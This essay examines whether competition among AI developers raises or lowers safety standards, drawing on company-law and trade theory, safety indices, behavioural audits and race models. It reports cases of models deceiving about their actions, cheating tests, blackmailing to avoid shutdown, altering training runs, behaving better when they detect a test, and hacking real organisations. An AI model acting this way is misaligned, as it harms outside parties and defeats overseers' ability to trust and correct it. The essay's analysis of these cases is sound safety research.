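# Whether market competition raises or lowers AI safety standards

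## The two theories and the questions that decide between them

AI developers compete on what their models can do, on price and on how soon they release. Each also works to a safety standard, meaning the level of care it takes, whether that level comes from a law, its own published policy or what its staff do in practice. People disagree on how competition affects this standard. In one theory, competition causes a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its standard because rivals have done so or may do so. In the other, it causes trading up, in which a stricter standard spreads because keeping access to a market or to customers is worth the cost of meeting it. Both theories come from older arguments about American company law and international trade, and they rest on assumptions from those fields that may not hold for AI.

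### The race to the bottom in company law

The idea of a race starts in the *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933), in its history of how the American states gave up their limits on business corporations. The case, *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee* (1933), concerned a 1931 Florida law meant to protect independent retailers from chains. The law charged shops a licence fee that rose with the number of shops their owner had, and thirteen companies sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down only the provisions that raised the fee when an owner's shops lay in more than one county, but Brandeis would have upheld the whole law.

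An American company can take its charter from any state, even if it does all its business elsewhere, and that state's law governs its internal affairs. For much of the nineteenth century, states set strict limits in their charters. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890, and it barred companies from owning shares in one another except in a few cases. New Jersey offered looser terms and was the first state to give companies a general power to hold other companies' stock. New York loosened its own law in 1890, after companies had begun to take their charters from New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric on the ground that the firm would otherwise go to New Jersey, and the state revised its law again later that year. Companies kept leaving. In the first seven months of 1899, New Jersey chartered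 1,336 companies with a combined authorised capital of more than $2 billion. Brandeis called the race "one not of diligence but of laxity" and wrote that the big industrial states gave up their limits because they thought it futile to insist on them, not because they had come to think them undesirable.

The phrase "race for the bottom", which most later writers changed to "race to the bottom", comes from William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. His 1974 paper *Federalism and Corporate Law* criticized Delaware, which had replaced New Jersey as the leading state for corporate charters. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) sets out his argument. Of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973, 606 had Delaware charters, and chartering companies brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. Cary argued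 that because managers decide where a company incorporates, a state that depends on charter revenue will write law that favors managers at shareholders' expense, and that Delaware will match any better offer from another state. He wanted Congress to set a federal minimum of shareholder protection.

Ralph Winter, then also a law professor, answered in 1977 that Cary had left out the investors. If managers choose a state whose law is bad for shareholders, investors will pay less for the shares, and the company will have to raise money on worse terms than its rivals. That lowers profits, and the share price falls further. A bidder can then buy the company cheaply, replace the managers and move the charter to a state with better law. Managers who see this coming will pick law that investors like, and states that want charters will have to supply it. Winter agreed that states were competing for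 charters, but thought the competition was improving their law.

Later evidence tends to support Winter, but this is disputed. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, concludes from the data that competition has tended to produce company law that matches what investors want. Loewenstein found that Cary's predictions had not come true after twenty-five years, but doubted that states compete for charters, as both theories assume. He argued that outside Delaware, states hardly try to win charters, and legislators mostly amend company law according to their own view of good policy. Romano replies that states compete defensively, revising their codes after Delaware does and after local firms have left for Delaware.

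For AI, the reason competition did little damage in company law matters more than the finding itself. Romano points out that company law governs managers and shareholders, and that its costs and benefits fall on those same people. It therefore has no significant externality, which is a harm or benefit to someone who is neither buyer nor seller. In his dissent, Brandeis worried instead about shopkeepers, workers and small towns, who may hold no shares. Winter's mechanism does not protect them, because a share price falls only when shareholders expect to lose.

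### Trading up and the Brussels effect

The theory of trading up comes from work on consumer and environmental rules. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) argued that economic integration can push such rules toward those of the stricter jurisdictions, which he called the California effect, after the state whose car emission rules spread to other states. A business that sells in California must meet the state's rules, and because one production line is cheaper than two, it may build everything to the stricter standard. The introductory essay to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume that grew out of Vogel's book, notes that the public expects global competition to weaken national rules, but that virtually all the scholars who have examined this claim dispute it.

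*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford 2012) applied the idea to the European Union. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules on food, chemicals, privacy and much else beyond the EU's borders because firms choose to apply them worldwide. No treaty requires firms to do this, and nobody threatens them with sanctions at home. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014), a shorter version of the article, gives five conditions for the effect.

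- Market size. A company weighs what it sells in the strict jurisdiction against what it could sell elsewhere and against the cost of adapting. An EU directive on recyclable parts and heavy metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese makers, who sold many, adapted.
- Regulatory capacity. The jurisdiction needs officials with the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them, or to shut them out of the market.
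- Strict rules. A government may have the capacity and not the will. A firm that meets the strictest rule has usually met the laxer ones as well, so only the strictest jurisdiction exports its standard. In consumer and environmental protection that was the United States until the 1980s, and the EU after that.
- Targets that cannot move away, which Bradford calls inelastic. Consumers stay where they live, so a seller must either follow their rules or give up their custom. Capital can leave. After the United States tightened its rules on corporate responsibility in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, scholars disagreed on whether the act had raised standards worldwide or had cost American stock exchanges their foreign listings.
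- Conduct that is costly to split by market, or "non-divisible". A company can obey a strict rule in Europe and go on as before everywhere else. It will apply the rule worldwide only if a single version is cheaper, or if law or technology makes two versions impossible. An article in the *Revue Européenne du Droit* gives this condition the most analytical weight, because it explains why a company follows one rule globally in some fields and several rules in others.

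EU rules can spread through company practice without any change in foreign law. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect and cites privacy and food safety, where much of global business followed EU rules while American law stayed the same. Sometimes exporters that have already paid to adapt then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors that sell only at home. Bradford calls this the de jure effect. The article takes no position on whether strict rules are desirable, and a poor rule can also spread widely.

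In light of the Delaware case, the two theories conflict less than their names suggest. A company can move its charter by filing some paperwork, but it can't move its customers in Lyon. Governments are under pressure to loosen their rules when what they regulate can leave, but when it has to stay, the government of a large market can be as strict as it likes and sellers will mostly accept it. Winter's case is an exception because charters are mobile and yet, on Romano's reading, the law mostly served the investors it was supposed to protect. It did so because investors could see what bad law cost them and could pay less for the shares.

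### Competition between governments and competition between firms

Brandeis and Cary wrote about governments that use their rules to compete for charters and fees. Most arguments about AI are about firms that compete for customers, where the standards at stake are a company's own testing, security and willingness to delay a release. People apply theories about one kind of competition to the other without saying so, but the evidence doesn't carry over. Finding that governments rarely weaken pollution rules to attract factories would be weak evidence about whether a company will cut a month of safety tests to release before a rival. Likewise, New Jersey's success with lax charters doesn't prove that customers prefer a careless product.

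The Brussels effect involves both governments and firms. A government writes the rule, but firms spread it for their own reasons, and other governments may play no part. Bradford describes it more as one jurisdiction's ability to override the rest than as an upward race between regulators. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, uses "race to the top" in a different sense, to mean that firms copy each other's safety practices without a rule requiring them to. Winter's argument is the closest precedent for that claim, since it also relies on people with money to reward the better choice.

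Both kinds of competition can affect the same AI company. A legislature may weaken a bill for fear that developers will go elsewhere, and the developers may also cut corners for fear of falling behind each other. A law that binds all developers equally would address the corner-cutting, provided the legislature has not already weakened it to keep them from leaving.

### The AI market

The market centres on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest capability available. They sell mainly to consumers, who use a chat application for free or by subscription, and to businesses, which connect their own software to the model and usually pay by the amount of text it processes. Many of these businesses build products on the model, such as coding tools or customer service assistants, whose users may never learn which model they are using.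 Some companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter within the terms of a licence. Some of the companies that release open-weight models also keep other models on their own servers. A developer can watch for misuse of a model on its own servers and add safeguards later, but it can't do either for copies that people have downloaded.

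### Four questions to ask of a safety practice

The older debates depended on a few facts about who pays, who knows and who can leave. For AI, these become four questions, which are best asked about one practice at a time because "safety" covers too many different things for a single answer.

*Who bears the harm?* If the buyer does, the buyer has a reason to pay for safeguards, as Winter's shareholders did. If the harm is an externality, customers don't take it into account when they buy, and a company that spends money to prevent it bears a cost that its less careful rivals avoid.

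*Can buyers see the difference?* Winter relied on the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that share prices reflect available information, including the quality of a state's law. AI customers have no such price to guide them. When they cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, both get the same price, and the careless one keeps the money it saved on safety. This can happen even when the harm falls on the buyers themselves.

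*How much is being first worth?* The first-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a firm gets by releasing before its rivals. Testing delays release. Where the advantage is large, that delay costs more than the testers' wages, and a company may skip tests it would otherwise have paid for. Speed has little to do with Winter's argument or Bradford's, because an exporter that meets an EU rule three months late loses three months of sales but can still sell in the EU afterward.

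*Can a rule bind every seller?* A rule that binds every seller removes the advantage of carelessness, but one that binds only some may shift business to the others. In Brandeis's account, New York could not keep its restrictions because companies could get their charters in other states. Cary's remedy was a federal minimum standard. The EU is in a strong position because sellers cannot take its consumers with them if they leave.

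### Two practices within one company

One example is a developer that wants to reduce wrong answers from a model that a bank uses to answer account holders' questions. When the model gets a fee wrong, the bank refunds the money and handles the complaint. Before signing a contract, the bank can test several models on a few thousand of its own questions and count the errors. The developer can keep improving accuracy after release, so care adds little delay. Contract law and consumer law already apply to the bank and its supplier. The answers to all four questions favour care, so competition should lower the error rate. The pressure is weaker for rare errors, which a trial of that size will miss, and for errors that an account holder acts on and never reports.

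The same developer also wants to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon. It may hire specialists to test the model before release, train the model to refuse certain requests and run filters that block them. In this case the victims would be strangers. The bank would notice no benefit from these safeguards, and a pharmaceutical company may notice only that a filter has blocked a legitimate question. Ordinary customers can't check whether the safeguards work, because nothing visible happens when they do. The specialists do their testing just before release, when a delay hurts the developer most. A law on such safeguards may not reach a supplier abroad, or a user who has downloaded an open-weight model and trained the refusals out of it.

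The company does have some reason of its own to take care, because a disaster traced to its model could bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its customers. But it can lose no more than it owns, which may be far less than the damage, and if a rival's model caused the disaster, the careful company would probably suffer much of the backlash anyway. We should therefore expect some protection without a law, but less than the public would choose. The two practices can also move in opposite directions in the same release, as when the new model makes fewer mistakes about bank fees but has had less testing for weapons. An observer who looked at only one practice could report either trading up or a race to the bottom, depending on which one it was.

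### Whether the change lasts

A standard can also go up in one release and down in the next. Scholars of trade often use the word "ratchet" for a change in a standard that is hard to reverse. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, describe the California effect as a ratcheting upwards of rules toward those of stricter jurisdictions. On this description, the theory also requires something to hold the standard in place after the original pressure has gone. A retooled factory can do this, as can a statute that exporters have lobbied for at home. A company's published safety policy is a weaker hold, because the company can rewrite it.

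Standards can also ratchet downward. When New Jersey tightened its company law again in 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, the old limits did not return elsewhere, because companies could get the terms they wanted from Delaware.

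## How to measure whether a safety standard has risen or fallen

Outsiders can judge a developer's safety standard by its written commitments, the tests it runs, the safeguards it uses, the behaviour of its models, and the harm those models do. These measures did not all change in the same direction in 2025 and 2026. Leading companies weakened some of their pledges while their models scored better on behavioural tests. Several companies then reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

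### One grade for everything: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, combines all four measures into one grade in its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

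| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received a lower grade, one received a higher grade and three did not change. Some of these changes look larger in letter grades than they are in points. OpenAI's 2.28 is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, and the institute's text lists the same score as a C+. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss. A D starts at 1.0, so if the institute used the same cutoffs in winter, xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

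The institute also changed its method between the two editions. It kept 35 indicators and added two to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and the company's response to them, the other on military use. Both are more likely to lower a grade than to raise it. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so if the new indicators lowered a company's grade in that domain by one full letter, its overall score would drop by about 0.17, far more than the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+. A new reviewer joined the panel, and for the first time xAI did not return the survey. Mistral's inclusion added a failing grade to the list without any change in a company's conduct.

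A fair comparison would use only the 35 old indicators and the returning reviewers. Readers cannot make that comparison from the published results, because the reviewers grade whole domains, choose their own weights and keep their individual grades confidential. The index is better evidence of the gap between companies in one edition than of small changes between editions. Its average also hides differences between domains. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, and a company could make up for a weaker pledge by publishing more documents.

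### Written commitments

Most of the evidence on commitments comes from safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Five of the nine companies have one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Readers can compare old and new versions to see exactly what changed, which is impossible for most other safety practices.

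The length of a framework is a poor guide to its strictness. The Future of Life Institute found that all five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger line, in some cases by making the pause depend on their rivals. Standards would therefore appear to have risen if measured by the number of topics covered, but to have fallen if measured by binding promises.

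Two useful questions are what result would force the company to act and who could overrule the decision. The reviewers found that few frameworks quantify their thresholds. At OpenAI, leadership can override the internal safety advisory group. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release.

A company's safety practice can be looser or stricter than its written policy. The company may keep a strict promise on paper and ignore it when a release is due, or drop the promise while its staff go on testing as thoroughly as before. Dropping the promise still matters, because employees and regulators can no longer hold the company to it.

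### Tests and safeguards carried out

Developers report most of their own testing, mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Some of the simplest measures are whether a test took place and whether it finished before release. The Future of Life Institute reported that almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety tests, and that none had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model had ended only after a period of broad use inside the company.

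When a company publishes nothing about a safeguard, outsiders can't tell whether it has a weak one or a good one that it keeps private. The institute acknowledges this problem and also has to assume that what companies do report is true. It does not grade the security that protects a model's parameters from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

Published reports can mislead too. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, concluded that Anthropic's document overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and understated how serious some safety regressions were. The analysis found similar limits in OpenAI's and Google's system cards, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did on some points. Critics can find more problems when a company discloses more.

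*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether they describe their training data. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. Much of the drop from 2024 may come from changes in the method. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies that scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14), and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the average would be about 50.

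Even so, some of the decline looks real. Of the nine companies the index scored in both years, seven scored lower the second time, including Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Only IBM and Writer improved, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, which stricter scoring cannot explain. But the index measures openness, so a company that openly reports careless work can still score well.

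### How the models behave

Researchers can also test the models directly instead of relying on how careful a company says it is. Anthropic released a free tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. An AI model called the auditor receives a short scenario, such as one in which the model being tested is a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor simulates the user and the software tools over many turns and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other traits.

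Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) applied the tool to models from several developers. The researchers ran each model through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored each model's 362 transcripts. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most traits. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. xAI's Grok 4 was the exception, often taking actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribing them when questioned.

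Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, described the same trend over time in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He recalled that models from early 2025 cheated on programming tests and lied often, which worried him enough to write an internal memo. Between May and November of that year, Anthropic's audit scores improved with each of two successive releases, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time.

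Will Rinehart argues from these results that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools (*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, American Enterprise Institute, 2026). Automated audits give engineers a number to improve, and each failure they find makes the next one easier to correct. He adds that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

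The mechanism is plausible for faults that customers notice. A programmer will not keep paying for a coding model that fakes its test results. But Rinehart's evidence shows only that behaviour improved while companies were competing. xAI sold into the same market, and Grok 4 did not improve in the same way. Anthropic also gave Petri away to its rivals, which is hard to explain as an attempt to beat them, although the company may gain in reputation. Rinehart starts with the worry that companies will skimp on testing before a release, but his evidence is about how models behave, and a model can behave better on average even if its developer tests it for less time.

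Newer audit results are less consistent. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its internal audit, then reported a slight regression for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. Scores from different versions of an audit are hard to compare because they depend on which scenarios the researchers include. The Petri team treats its scores as meaningful mainly for ranking models on the same set of scenarios.

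Developers also train against these tests. Leike writes that audits have been useful in guiding Anthropic's work on its models, so a better score partly reflects practice on the kind of problem in the audit. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures outside the familiar tests. In 2025 they had found models that would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic has since reported large improvements on that test. In new simulations with models from six developers, some models secretly altered a training run or helped a company founder hide a payment from investors. These results show that other problems remain after developers fix a known one, but not how common they are, because the researchers were deliberately searching for failures.

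The most serious objection is that models may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Leike thought this had played only a small part in the 2025 improvement. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect a test, the model suspected tests less and behaved better. He said he could not speak for other companies' models.

Models have come to recognise tests more often since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reviews the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked a belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether that belief made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

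A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can now change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on the work, used one task for this comparison and calls the result tentative.

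Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* raises the concern that current models pursue the appearance of success at a task. Such a model could do well in an audit merely by appearing safe. The improvement in 2025 was probably real, at least for Anthropic's models, since Leike's team checked how much recognizing tests affected the results and found the effect small. Scores from late 2026 are weaker evidence unless the developer also reports how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

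### Harm in the world

Harm matters most and is the hardest of the four to count. The data come from lawsuits, news reports, government bodies and the companies themselves. Lawsuits come long after the event and contain allegations that a court may reject. Very rare disasters barely show up in the data. If careless practice caused a disaster once every fifty years on average, the chance of a decade passing without one would still be about 82%.

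In 2026 several developers disclosed incidents involving agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI announced on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) noted that OpenAI's models had also hacked another company. Reports about Meta and Google followed in August and September, in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

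Almost none of these announcements came in the spring, and a cluster came from July to September. The increase could mean that models had become more dangerous, that developers were running many more agents, or that companies had started to look for incidents and publish them.

Anthropic's reviews show that the number of incidents a company finds depends on how thoroughly it looks. The company found its first three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, or roughly one incident in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, that the first scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low accident rate, because many of those transcripts come from settings where the model had no chance to reach an outside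 system.

Test conditions can greatly change the rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise with deliberate internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

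A useful count of incidents would date each one by when it happened, divide the total by the number of runs in which one could have happened, and record how hard the company searched. Without this information, the company that searches hardest will have the worst record. Publishing incidents can also be a sign that companies are taking more care, and in July one company disclosed incidents and another soon did the same.

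### Measuring care against capability

A developer can take more care every year and still fall behind the danger. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement does not match the higher stakes. A rough formula for expected harm makes the point:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of serious misbehaviour per task × average damage when it happens

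If a developer halves the chance that its agents misbehave on a task, but customers give them ten times as many tasks, expected harm is five times as high with the same damage per failure. If the new model can also break into computer systems that the old one couldn't, the damage per failure rises too. A behavioural audit measures roughly the chance of misbehaviour per task only, not the number of tasks or the damage per failure.

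Nobody can fill in this formula for a biological weapon, but one can compare a company's safeguards with those it once said a given capability would require. Russell, in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, said that companies had backed away from commitments to release systems only with safety measures that matched the systems' capabilities. By that test the standard has fallen, even if the companies now employ more testers.

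The absolute level of care is still worth recording because it helps to identify why care has fallen relative to capability. The company may have cut its precautions, or it may have improved them more slowly than capability grew. Competition could be responsible in both cases, since it also pushes companies to make models more capable. A law that requires a fixed set of tests would stop the cuts, but it would not keep up with the growth in capability.

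### Finding out whether competition was the cause

Once we know that a standard rose or fell, we still need to know what the company would have done without rivals, because three causes other than competition could produce the same change.

- Politics. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. If independent audits become common in 2027, the order will be a better explanation than customer demand.
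- New information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out on August 31, a month after the company disclosed its first incidents. A company with no competitors would also have had reason to act on them.
- Leaders' beliefs. Executives who come to think that a risk is small will spend less on it, whatever their rivals do. If they decide instead that a pause by one company would achieve nothing, competition has affected them through their beliefs, and the two causes are hard to separate.

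Timing can help distinguish competition from other causes of a change in safety standards. If competition shortens testing, a company should test for less time just after a rival releases a strong model. Changes that follow an election or a new legal deadline suggest politics, and changes that follow an accident suggest new information. Companies sometimes cite competition when they weaken a pledge, but this is weak evidence by itself because competition is a more comfortable reason to give than cost.

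A stronger comparison is between two practices in the same company over the same months, such as the bank's answers and the weapons tests in the earlier example, because both are subject to the same leaders and political climate. A leader who had lost interest in safety would probably have neglected both. If the company improves the answers while it cuts the weapons tests, competition is a better explanation.

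Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Stanford (2025) concluded from the wide spread of transparency scores that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. The spread does show that companies in the same industry have room to choose, but it doesn't rule out an effect of competition. If competition had lowered every company's score by twenty points, the gaps between them would be the same. In the same index, the four developers that sell only to businesses scored about five times as high as the others on disclosures about how they build their models. Their customers may have demanded these disclosures, but IBM and the other three also differ from consumer chatbot companies in many other ways.

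A law that covers only some developers offers another test. If the covered companies add a safeguard and similar companies outside the law do not, the law is the likely cause. If the others follow, customers or rivals may have spread the practice. None of these comparisons will give a precise estimate because there are so few frontier developers, so records of individual decisions will often be more useful. For example, an internal email with instructions to cut a test short because a rival is about to release a model would be direct evidence of competition's effect in that case.

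## What models of racing firms predict

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a new model and must choose between releasing it now and spending a few more months on safety tests. The market is worth 100. If both release at the same time, early or late, each gets 50. If only one releases early, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Early release also carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs the developer responsible 100 and outsiders 500, so a developer that releases early has an expected accident loss of 10. The table shows each developer's expected earnings, with A's figure first.

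| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| A releases early | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B waits, A earns 70 by releasing early and 50 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 40 by also releasing early and 20 by waiting. A earns more by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So even if both companies judge the risk correctly, they both release early and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited.

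Releasing early gains a company 30 in sales and costs it 10 in expected accidents. If the first mover's share fell below 60, the gain would be less than 10 and each company would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. Waiting would also be better if an accident cost the company more than 300, because a 10% chance of that loss outweighs the 30 in sales. The companies ignore the 500 that outsiders lose, so both would release early however large that loss was. If a court made the company pay for all the damage, 600 in total, the expected cost would rise to 60 and both would wait.

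Published models of AI races add more competitors, imperfect tests and rivals who react to one another. Most also predict that companies will take too little care, but they differ on what happens when one company holds back.

### What a head start is worth

The outcome of this game depends on the 80, which is an invented figure. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage. Early users supply prompts and corrections that improve the model, and a better model attracts more users. A developer with the best internal model can use it to write code and build the next model sooner. Customers who have arranged their work around one supplier find it harder to leave. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) adds a better reputation and first pick of hardware and talent.

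These are reasons to expect an advantage, but they don't establish its size. Choi and colleagues also cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the benefit of user data may be weak when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops learning from more of it. A developer that arrives three months late with a better model might then win back most of the customers, and the split would be closer to 50 than to 80. In the models below, the modeller chooses the size of the advantage.

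### More competitors, and more knowledge about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of the race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

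Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Take first the case in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

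*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*) and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, all teams choose complete safety. Below that, the risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take more precautions. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions. For *e* = 1 and μ = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

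| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, the race is more dangerous when teams know more and when there are more of them. But adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

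*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

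When the number of firms exceeds a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe in a market with only a few developers.

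### Releasing first or watching a rival

In Armstrong's model, teams make one choice and never learn from one another. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can each release a system in the first period or wait until the second, and a firm that waits can test its system in the meantime. Each system may be unsafe. If a firm releases an unsafe system, it causes an accident and the firm withdraws it, which prevents further damage. A firm can also learn about its own system from its rival's release, because the two systems are built in similar ways and may share faults.

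If tests catch every unsafe system, the two firms together would earn most by waiting, provided that an untested release loses money on average. Let |*E*| be the size of that loss, and let *G* be what a firm expects to gain later from having gone first:

*G* = δ × (chance that both systems are safe) × (*k* − ½)

Here *k* is the share of the market that the first mover keeps once its rival arrives, and δ is the weight that firms put on the second period. If *G* is larger than |*E*|, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If *G* is below half of |*E*|, both wait. In between, each firm does what it expects the other to do. A firm risks less by releasing early if its rival does too, because the firms split the market and each bears half the expected loss. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this middle range to a fear of missing out.

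Firms are more likely to race when their systems are similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the firm that moves first can expect a competitor later and has more reason to secure customers now.

The next table applies their formulas to a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe. In this example, an accident costs a firm five times its profit from serving the whole market for one period, and both periods count equally.

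| First mover's later share | Are the risks linked? | Unsafe systems caught by tests | Best reply if the rival waits | Best reply if the rival releases early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Completely | All | Release | Release |
| 80% | Not at all | All | Wait | Release |
| 60% | Completely | All | Wait | Wait |
| 60% | Completely | 75% | Release | Wait |

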